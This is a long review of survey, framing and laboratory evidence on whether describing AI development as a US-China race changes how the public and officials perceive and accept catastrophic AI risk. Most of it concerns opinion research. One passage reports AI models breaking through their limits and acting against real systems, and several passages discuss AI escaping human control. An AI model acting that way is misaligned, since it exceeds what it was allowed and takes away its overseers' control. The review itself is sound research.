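### What this experiment could not detect

The control group also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a message to the race frame and could not measure the effect of the frame itself. If, hypothetically, the opening sentence had raised support for military investment by ten points, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not have revealed the increase. This also makes the failure of the nationalist message less surprising, since it was a more insistent version of what the control group had read.

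Some of the control group had probably read the war-risks warning too. The questionnaire also asked each person to consider five of thirteen policy problems involving AI, and the entry on a US-China arms race contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents. That entry went to 766 people, 38 percent of the sample. If the appendix follows the order of the questionnaire, they saw it before the experiment, which would have made the groups more alike and the effects smaller.

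Another difficulty is that Zhang and Dafoe asked these groups what the government should do, not how dangerous AI was. The investment statement includes the phrase "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race", so agreeing with it means accepting some risk. But one person might agree because she thinks military AI is fairly safe, and another because he thinks it is terrifying and doesn't want China to be the only country that has it.

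A survey of 9,000 people in nine countries suggests that many people support military AI despite seeing risk in AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about six military uses, from decision support to fully autonomous killing. Contrary to their expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive. They suggest that this is because some people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. The survey can't establish causation, because it didn't randomly assign people to read different messages. But researchers who treat high support for military AI as a sign of low perceived risk could be misreading it.

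Zhang and Dafoe also asked about danger elsewhere in the survey. Before reading the messages, respondents put the chance of AI causing widespread global harm within ten years at 45 percent on average. Near the end, they rated how good or bad it would be for humanity if machines could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. The report gives these later answers for the sample as a whole, but anyone with the data could split them by message group to see whether urging people to beat China changed how dangerous they thought AI was. This would take little work, though it still wouldn't compare race framing with no race framing.

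The survey is also eight years old. In 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate American or Chinese AI research, 10 percent called the American effort the best in the world, 7 percent said so of the Chinese one, and about a quarter had no opinion. Many respondents may never have heard of an AI arms race before. By June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) was asking 3,488 American adults which of the two countries was more advanced and how much it mattered for the United States to lead. One more paragraph about the race may have little effect on people who have heard about it for years. They also already think of AI as a race, so researchers can no longer assume that a control group that reads nothing about a race isn't thinking about one.

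### When another country builds the weapon

Researchers studying autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have come closer to comparing rivalry with no rivalry. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public opposition to these weapons depends on context, and that support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary.

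*AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 preprint, reports an experiment with 2,500 American respondents. Some were told that rivals or allies of the United States were already developing AI weapons. This increased their support for the weapons but didn't change their support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Together with the near-zero correlation in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, this suggests that competition can increase support for a weapon without reducing support for international cooperation to limit it.

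In Gallup's 2025 polling, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. But Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinions changed once people believed another country was working on such weapons.

The preprint's explanation is that worries about security can override people's opposition to taboo weapons. But a British autonomous weapon doesn't threaten the United States, so if news about allies' weapons also raises support, something besides fear must be involved. Perhaps the weapons seem more normal or inevitable once a friendly country has them. That would resemble the laboratory markets in which traders made more harmful trades when they believed others were doing so.

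Autonomous weapons also differ from AI that could cause a catastrophe. If an enemy has a weapon and one's own army doesn't, building it may reduce the danger, so people who change their minds on hearing about a rival may be reasoning well. But building a second AI system that might escape human control adds to the danger. People who don't notice this difference might apply the same reasoning to advanced AI, which would raise the risk they accept without changing the risk they perceive. The experiment measured support for weapons, so it doesn't show whether people make this mistake.

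### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi at the University of Zurich ran experiments on whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The experiments are useful here because they measured perceived risk properly.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and their lead texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups. One group read five items about existential threats, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers ran the experiment in 2024 with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

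In the first round, the researchers asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They then realised that this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so they added separate questions about the likelihood of each harm within ten years and the size of its impact.

In the first round, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, which if anything is evidence against distraction. In the last round the difference shrank to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the ordinary 5 percent threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if none of the hypotheses were true.

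The headlines' modest effect on fear of catastrophe was clear only on the five-point scale. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the correction. Reading five items in a row about AI ending humanity changed people's answers only slightly, so one sentence about a race with China would probably change them less.

Surprisingly, people rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, as about equal to the impact of present ones. Taken literally, this means that extinction would be no worse than biased software and lost jobs, which few people can believe. More likely, they don't take extinction seriously enough to imagine it, or they use the scale to express general concern. Either way, a ten-point rating of impact is a poor measure of how severe someone thinks a catastrophe would be, and a race experiment that used the same question would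 have the same problem.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that this finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Race talk could likewise use up a committee's hearing time even if it did not distract individuals.

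### Racing a danger and racing a rival

Psychologists have tested the word "race" in messages about climate change rather than AI. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave people a short article about American efforts to reduce carbon emissions. It referred to a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply the issue of climate change. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, 3,000 Americans took part, and the war and race versions differed only in their metaphors. For example, the country wanted to "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and "go after" it in the race version.

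People who read the war version saw more urgency and more risk than people who read the race version, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Those who read the plain version tended to fall in between. It made no difference whether the article stressed emission goals in the near or the distant future. The psychologists think the war version had more effect because war brings to mind death, destruction and the consequences of defeat, which makes people want to avoid losing.

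The climate article doesn't show that calling AI development a race makes people see less danger in it than a plain description would, or that "arms race", being closer to war, makes them see more. The opponent in that article is climate change, which is also the danger, whereas the opponent in the AI race is China. A message that makes people fear the opponent more would therefore make them more afraid of China, not necessarily of AI.

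Speed also reduces the danger in a race against a threat and increases it in a race against a rival. A fire crew that goes faster saves more of the house, but two lorry drivers racing each other down a mountain road are more likely to crash if they speed up. So someone who feels more urgency about a race against climate change will want to cut emissions sooner, while someone who feels more urgency about a race against China may want to skip a safety test.

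So the climate experiment supports a narrower prediction, that warlike language about AI will make the rival look more threatening than sporting language does. It is unclear whether that fear would then spread to the technology itself. The experiment also suggests describing AI safety as a race to learn how to control powerful systems before anyone builds them, a wording that nobody seems to have tested on the public. In that kind of race, urgency would be a reason to spend more on safety.

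*War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018), a review covering subjects from cancer to crime, found that warlike language reliably conveys urgency, but that its consequences depend so much on context that blanket verdicts on it are a mistake. Its effects vary even on climate, where *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) compared Republicans and Democrats. According to Lancaster University's description of the results, war metaphors made both groups more anxious, especially Republicans, but it was Democrats who became more willing to act. An experiment on race messages that measured only alarm or only policy views could therefore be wrong about which group the messages affected most.

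### Newer experiments and the missing one

Experiments on public opinion about AI have multiplied, but the recent ones don't vary race messages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025 in seven countries, including China and the United States. Respondents judged packages of rules whose features the researchers varied at random. They generally preferred safety to innovation and international to national approaches. The researchers varied the risks and benefits of AI in workplaces, policing and war, but the design they describe has no message about a race.

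Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The study measured what might get people to act, which is closer to attention than to perceived risk, because a person can think extinction quite possible and still not consider it a good reason to write to a senator.

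*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* is the only recent test of a US-China AI confrontation that also asked for probabilities. It had only 42 participants, all from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. They estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries within a hundred years. About half of them first imagined being the US president when China is about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI and advisers recommend an immediate strike.

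Thirty-eight percent of those who read the scenario authorised the strike. Yet the group that read it also thought cooperation more likely than the control group did. On average, they put the chance of an agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons at 48 percent, against 39 percent in the control group, and the chance of a joint pause in AI development at 19 percent, against 13. The combined result is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with about twenty people in each group, a few unusual answers could produce it. The respondents had also thought about AI risk far more than most people, and the questions were about cooperation, not the chance of catastrophe.

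The missing experiment, which would separate the effect of racing language from that of information about China, wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could use four texts about the same new AI system. The first would describe the system and its dangers in plain terms. The second would add facts about Chinese investment in the same neutral tone. The third would use the language of winning and losing without mentioning China, perhaps by describing competing companies, and the fourth would combine that language with the facts. If only the texts with the Chinese facts changed people's answers, race talk would be working mainly by informing them, correctly or not. If the language changed answers without the facts, that would look more like a framing effect in the strict sense.

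The questions in these experiments matter as much as the messages. To distinguish the risk people perceive from the risk they accept, researchers would need to ask how likely people think loss of control is, in percent, and separately what chance of it they would tolerate in return for staying ahead.

An experiment with the four texts would also need to be fairly large. If answers varied as much as in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, it would need about 500 people per group, as that survey had, for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 2,000 per group. The last Zurich round had about 1,200 per group, which is enough for a difference of about 0.13, so a research team with a similar budget could run the experiment and expect to detect all but very small effects.

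## What officials do and say

Officials are harder to recruit than members of a polling panel, and nobody seems to have run an experiment on them either to test whether framing AI as a race changes how they perceive catastrophic risk. Researchers have instead recorded which emails about AI get responses from legislators, asked officials how much danger they see and how much they would accept, and tested whether politicians react to framing much as other people do.

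### What legislators clicked on

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) report a field experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 legislative offices across all 50 states. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random.

Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, only some background on the think tank. Each type had one version that stressed technological competition and another that stressed ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

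Schiff and Schiff then counted the offices that clicked on the links, or that registered for or attended a webinar on AI in December 2021. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The competition and ethics emails also did equally well, and they report that this was true in both parties.

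The gains are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34 percent gain would mean that 13 or 14 in every 100 responded to a story.

Researchers can learn very little about perceived risk from a click, which is only a small sign of attention. An aide who opens a fact sheet on competition with China may fear that America will lose, or may be writing a speech in favour of subsidies, but the researchers record one click in either case. They don't learn how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, or what chance of one she would accept. The stories they describe were also not about catastrophe.

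The experiment also could not show whether talk of competition takes attention away from AI's dangers, as the finite pool of attention hypothesis predicts, because each office received only one email on one subject. To test this, researchers would have to send a second email about loss of control and see whether the offices that had just read about China were less likely to open it. The experiment had no group that read about AI without either frame.

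The competition emails covered both economic and geopolitical matters, which *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) treats as two separate frames. An office interested in AI jobs and one worried about the Chinese military might therefore have clicked on the same email for different reasons.

The result suggests that legislators will listen to talk about AI even when it doesn't mention competition. But it dates from a year before ChatGPT's release, and offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more than the others. Few legislators are still new to the subject, so the result may not hold today.

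### What they said and how they voted

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited the same legislators to take a survey in December 2021. Only 129 offices, about 2 percent, replied. Of these, 73 percent preferred the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are "a major concern" to the statement that its benefits for innovation are tremendous and the risks will not be too difficult to address. The parties barely differed, with 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans choosing the first statement. Those who replied may well have cared more about AI than those who didn't.

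Legislators' answers to twelve of the questions fell largely along a single line, with innovation at one end and ethics, regulation and careful management at the other. This line accounted for 54 percent of the variation in the answers. Among the members of the public whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed, by contrast, support for military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation. But part of the trade-off in the legislators' answers was built into the questionnaire, because several of the twelve questions made them choose, for instance between keeping the United States the global leader in AI and making sure that AI respects human rights.

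The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. On average, both parties ranked academic researchers and think tanks second on ethical and social issues but third on national security and economic competitiveness. The drop is only one place in a small sample, but it is consistent with the suspicion that talk of a race changes whom officials listen to.

Votes are better evidence than clicks or rankings, though harder to interpret. Jacobson and colleagues followed a 2019 Idaho bill on software that judges use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the sponsor began to stress transparency instead, and a Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously. But the sponsor's side had also dropped the requirement to show that the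 software was free from bias, and a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft the bill. A legislator who changed her mind could have been responding to the new framing, the weaker bill or the lobbyists.

Officials are hard to recruit for experiments, but researchers can study each one's positions on many bills. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how Adam Zelizer did this while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators the briefings on four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare each legislator's positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the others, which gave him about 1,200 legislator-bill pairs. Researchers could use the same method to test race framing by adding a paragraph about China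 to half of the briefings on AI bills.

### Seeing more risk than they would accept

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked national security practitioners directly about catastrophe and how much risk of it society should accept. They ran the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing the survey. 111 people completed it.

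Eighty-seven percent of them worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Almost half of this group had served in the Department of Defense, a third in the Executive Office of the President and 17 percent in Congress.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that AI operates outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
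| How likely is it that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10%; most gave a lower figure, typically between 1% and 5% |
| How much catastrophic risk should society accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more, including 12% who said 20% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
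| How should the country balance speed of development against safety? | 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29% did the same for speed |

These practitioners clearly do not think that AI is safe, but their first two answers are far apart. Someone who puts the chance of AI operating outside human control at 33 percent and the chance of a catastrophe at 3 percent must think that at least ten in eleven such episodes would kill fewer than 10 million people. Perhaps respondents were imagining software agents that temporarily exceed their instructions, not machines that nobody can ever stop. On 21 July, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed one of several incidents that summer in which AI models broke through their limits and acted against real systems. If those incidents count as AI operating outside human control, the chance is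 now 100 percent. The 33 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how likely practitioners think a lasting loss of control is.

Among the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both the second and third questions, 45 percent put the chance of catastrophe in a higher range than the most they thought society should accept. Another 16 percent put it in the same range, so in total 61 percent gave an estimate that met or exceeded their own limit.

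The summary of the findings goes further, saying that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, but this doesn't follow from the figures. Only 25 people placed the risk above their limit, fewer than half of the 56 and less than a quarter of the 111. The nine whose estimate and limit fell in the same range could have been slightly above or below their limit. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error around the 61 percent would run from about 48 to 73 percent.

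The sample also wasn't random. The Future of Life Institute funded the project, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in the risks of AI are probably overrepresented. The foreword nevertheless calls 111 "a sample size designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased". Size can't ensure that, because a thousand answers collected by IST through the same networks would have had the same bias, with smaller margins of error.

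Still, the IST survey is unusual in asking for perceived risk and acceptable risk separately. Every respondent's question about acceptable risk used race language, citing the benefits of "AI leadership", so the answers don't show whether the prospect of leading made respondents more tolerant of risk. IST could find out by giving half of its next sample a version that offers other benefits, such as medical advances, without leadership.

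About 12 percent of respondents would tolerate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so some people of this kind would already accept the double-digit risks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned about. But some of those respondents may expect enormous benefits from AI and care little about China.

### Speed, safety and whether to race

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the balance between speed and safety as "slightly skewed toward caution". The difference between 32 and 29 percent is about three people. The middle option was the most popular answer, while 12 percent strongly prioritized safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritized speed.

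The published figures don't show whether many practitioners see more danger than they would accept and still don't put safety first. Thirty-four people put the danger at or above their own limit, and about 36 leaned towards safety, so the two groups could be nearly the same people. IST has the individual answers and could check.

Respondents differed on whether to race at all when they wrote in their own words about what the national security community fails to understand about AI. Some stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to spend more on arms control measures, even if this meant less capable AI. One thought that leaders had "focused too much on the risk", and another expected AI to become more powerful and dangerous sooner. The report doesn't give the number of respondents in each camp. On the opportunities AI offers, it describes those who put American primacy first as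 a vocal minority, and says that more respondents hoped to prevent a conflict than to win one.

The multiple-choice answers are consistent with this. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. Fifty-four percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while only 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. Just 10 percent chose to prioritize AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what a race to AGI would aim to build. People who work in national security and worry about China can still not want that race.

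Seventy-two percent of respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats, while 39 percent ranked people gradually handing over control to AI that high. This is consistent with security officials looking for enemies before accidents. On nuclear weapons, however, respondents most feared a war that nobody intended. Of the 42 who answered a separate set of questions on the subject, 62 percent put mistaken AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share chose people trusting the machine too much under time pressure. Nuclear specialists may pay more attention to accidents because people in their field have spent decades thinking about false alarms. If so, loss of control over AI might get more attention from some parts of the security establishment than from others.

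Several respondents doubted that anyone would act on a warning. They said there was no threshold or procedure for making a decision based on a sign of danger, and one predicted that "safety will likely continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. According to the foreword, the community has reached the right conclusion but its institutions have failed to act on it.

This may be right, but the survey mixes current officials with former ones, who may be freer to worry because they no longer have to defend a department's budget or please a president who wants to win. IST also kept every answer confidential, so respondents had less reason to play to an audience than members of Congress do when they tweet about AI. Confidential answers are probably a better guide than public ones to how much risk officials perceive, but they are a worse guide to what the same people will support in a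 meeting.

### Officials further from Washington

Most officials have never worked on national security, and they were already getting more worried about AI in 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it.

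| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |

The Biden administration's first restrictions on chip sales to China also came between the two surveys. Growing talk of an AI race in Washington evidently didn't stop local officials from becoming more pessimistic, or Republicans from warming to regulation. But local officials may hardly have noticed it. They answered "don't know" most often when asked about AI's effect on international conflicts (26 percent) and on the chance of a war between great powers (24 percent). More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

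The survey offers a weak test of solution aversion, which implies that Republicans, who were less keen on regulation, should have seen less danger than Democrats. Hatz and colleagues found that the parties held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits and differed mainly over policy. Jacobson and colleagues found much the same among state legislators. But the local officials in the survey rated the danger without being shown a remedy, unlike Campbell and Kay's participants, so solution aversion had less chance to affect their answers.

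Newer surveys of legislators are small and include no questions about catastrophe. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll answered by 40 members of Ohio's General Assembly. Only 3 percent thought people should avoid AI, and 10 percent saw it mainly as a threat to jobs. Seventy-three percent of the Democrats wanted the federal government to regulate AI, which would be eleven people if 15 of the respondents were Democrats, as the percentages suggest. Republicans were more divided, and 40 percent preferred state regulation while 28 percent preferred federal. The Ohio lawmakers sound more positive about AI than state legislators did in 2021, but the questions differ too much to show that views of the danger have changed.

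*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a policy Delphi in Europe, a method in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. Several panellists were more concerned about harms in the near and medium term than about existential risk. They treated geopolitical competition as a reason for international governance, whereas officials in Washington more often treat it as a reason to go faster. The panel also ranked the idea that regulation threatens innovation last among the key issues, though this may reflect who was on the panel more than the views of European governments.

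### Whether officials respond as the public does

If officials react to messages as the public does, the experiments in which race messages did little to change people's minds are good evidence about officials too. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites, such as officials and politicians, and ordinary citizens, and compared how much each treatment changed the two groups' answers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, report that he found a statistically significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests. The result held in many of the additional checks they ran.

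But a difference can be real without being statistically significant, especially when one of the groups is small. Suppose an experiment includes 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, and half of each group read a message about a race. If about half of the people in each group favour a policy, the message's effects on officials and on the public would have to differ by about 21 points to be significantly different. If the message moved officials by 15 points and the public not at all, the comparison would usually be counted as showing no difference. So Kertzer's count makes it unlikely that officials are fundamentally different from the public, but the two groups could still differ considerably on any one question.

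Kertzer also attributes many of the gaps between elite and public attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than elites' expertise, in an abstract excerpted by Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020). Anton Peez of Goethe University Frankfurt, summarizing this research, mentions differences in education, age and income. On this view, members of the public who match officials on these traits should hold similar opinions to them. In the local officials' survey, more educated respondents were less worried that AI would affect the chance of a great-power war, which hints that such differences might also shape views on AI.

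*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and people outside politics responded to decision tasks. It found the politicians "as or more subject to common choice anomalies", including framing effects. This is the best reason to think that officials might gamble to avoid losing a technological lead, as prospect theory predicts. It is also evidence against the common assumption that experienced politicians judge the odds the same way however a choice is worded. The tasks were not about AI, though, and the size of the effect could easily be different when officials have advisers and months to decide.

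Experiments like these leave out many of the pressures that officials face and voters don't. A senator who votes for safety tests may have to face an opponent who says she handed the lead to China, and a civil servant who recommends a pause may have to explain it to a minister. So race talk could affect officials' decisions more than the experiments suggest, even if it persuades them no more than anyone else.

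Competition could also make officials more willing to break rules. In five experiments, Curtis Bram gave local politicians, state legislators and members of the public opportunities to entrench their own party's power. The groups were about equally willing to do so. Committed ideologues, politicians from highly competitive districts and people who found their opponents especially threatening were the most willing. The opponents were domestic parties, and people who feel threatened may differ in other ways too, so the results can't prove that fear of China loosens officials' standards on AI. But they suggest that how close a contest is and how threatening the other side seems may matter more than whether the decision maker holds office.

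## Laboratory games about falling behind

In a laboratory game, researchers can set the winner's prize and the danger of hurrying, pay players according to how they do, and watch whether they hurry. Nobody can vary how close the real contest between America and China is to see how officials react.

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built such a game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Most were in their twenties, and 44 percent were South African. The participants were not officials, and their instructions mentioned technology but never AI.

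### How to play

Two strangers each play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, they simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The game lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knows which round is the last. The player who has gone further when it ends wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 if they tie.

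Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything she has earned in the game. The chance of a setback is the share of her moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Here is an invented game with the 60 percent cap.

| Round | Anna chooses | Ben chooses | Anna earns | Ben earns | Anna's total steps | Ben's total steps |
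|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

If the game ends here, Anna wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, worth £2.17. Three of her five moves were Unsafe, so she has a 36 percent chance (three-fifths of 60 percent) of losing all her points. Ben is certain to keep his 6.6 points, worth 13p.

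If Ben had chosen Unsafe in the fifth round, he would have tied. Each player would have had 58 points and a 36 percent chance of losing them, which is worth 37 points on average, far more than 6.6. A trailing player in this game has good reason to take risks even if she doesn't weigh losses more heavily than gains, so risky play by people who are behind isn't in itself evidence for prospect theory.

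The cap changes which choice earns the most over a whole game. These are the average earnings of a player who never changes her choice, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| Cap | Both always Safe | She is always Unsafe, the other always Safe | Both always Unsafe | She is always Safe, the other always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
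| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

With a cap of 60 or 90 percent, if players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, each should do what she expects her opponent to do. Her beliefs about the other player would then matter a great deal, and race talk gives people beliefs about their rivals. But real players can mix the two moves. One Unsafe move against an opponent who is always Safe wins the whole prize, and in a nine-round game with the 60 percent cap it carries a risk of under 7 percent.

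### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected more Safe play with the 90 percent cap than with the 60 percent cap. They also expected players' general taste for risk to predict their choices. To measure that taste, they had each player pick one of six coin-toss gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a toss between 2 and 70. The data supported neither hypothesis. The results about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing these results.

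| Comparison | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 60% cap against 90% cap | 55.8% and 56.4% of moves were Unsafe (p = 1) | Preregistered |
| Taste for risk | −0.05 (p = 0.15) | Preregistered |
| 10% cap against the other two | 64.0% of moves were Unsafe (p = 0.05 against each) | Exploratory; they added this group later |
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | +0.64 (p = 0.001), or +0.61 (p = 0.002) allowing for the player's own first move | Exploratory |
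| Player is one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.24 (p = 0.11), or −0.30 (p = 0.048) allowing for the player's own first move | Exploratory |

The numbers with plus and minus signs are changes in log-odds, the scale this kind of regression uses. If the chance of choosing Unsafe started at 50 percent, a change of +0.64 would raise it to 65 percent, and a change of −0.30 would lower it to 43 percent.

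The strongest result is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. But in Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the estimate for this tendency falls to +0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). They also warn that these are associations. If Anna is determined to race and Ben copies her, Ben's Unsafe moves will come just before many of Anna's, even though she would have made hers anyway.

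The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were ahead chose Safe more often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and only in some versions of the analysis. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the published coefficients add up to +0.17 for each step ahead, so she was if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe when ahead. The coefficient is also positive (+0.11, p < 0.1) in a simpler regression that includes both players' previous moves but assumes a lead has the same effect whatever those moves were. This may be partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those in front include many who like playing it.

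It is also unclear whether the cap caused the difference between the 10 percent group and the others. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited the 10 percent group after finishing with the others, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for nationality and the other players' moves.

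With the 90 percent cap, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players could expect about 7 points each if both always chose Unsafe and 59 if both always chose Safe.

### Everybody was in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the cap. Every player faced one opponent, could win a prize for getting further, and received the same instructions about a technological race. The experiment therefore shows how people behave in a race, but can't show how calling something a race affects them. Zhang and Dafoe's survey had the same limitation because its control group also read about an arms race.

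Another laboratory game could fill this gap cheaply. Researchers could keep every payoff the same and tell half the players that two companies are developing a technology, without using the words "race", "competitor" or "supremacy". If that half played Safe more often, the wording would explain the difference, because the incentives would be identical. Fernández Domingos and Han promised each player £2 and a bonus of at most £5. At those rates, paying 340 players would cost less than £2,400.

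The game helps separate perceived risk from acceptable risk. The screen showed each player the exact risk she had built up, so a player who switched to Unsafe after her opponent did was knowingly accepting that risk. This is what we would expect if believing that a rival will go ahead raises the risk people accept without changing the risk they perceive. Officials don't see an exact figure for the risk, though, and an official who wants to go faster can also persuade herself that the danger is small.

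The other large difference between the game and an AI catastrophe is who gets hurt. In the game, a setback ruins only the player who suffers it, and a player who loses the race faces no danger. If AI escapes human control, the country that came second is in as much danger as the winner.

In the invented game, Ben should still race even if a setback hit both players, because he has almost nothing to lose. If he held back, Anna's 36 percent risk would cut his 6.6 points to an average of 4.2. If he forced a tie, the players would keep their points only if both escaped a setback. That has a 41 percent chance, so his 58 points would be worth 24 on average.

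If he also brings £10 of his own to the game, worth 500 points, and a setback to either player would destroy it, he averages 324 points by staying behind and 229 by forcing a tie, so he should stay Safe. An AI catastrophe is more like this second version, because people who lose the race still have their lives and countries to lose. Players risking a couple of pounds of somebody else's money probably race more readily than they would if a setback could destroy their own savings.

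### Other contests

Economists have run laboratory contests since at least the 1980s, usually involving effort or gambles rather than safety. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize this work as showing that people often take greater risks when a risk can improve their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when more of the prize goes to the winner. Competitors who are far behind are usually unlikely to win, so the second finding is stronger evidence that trailing encourages gambling than Fernández Domingos and Han's own mixed results. But they add that the effect varies with the rules of the contest and the competitor's standing, sex, and past wins and losses.

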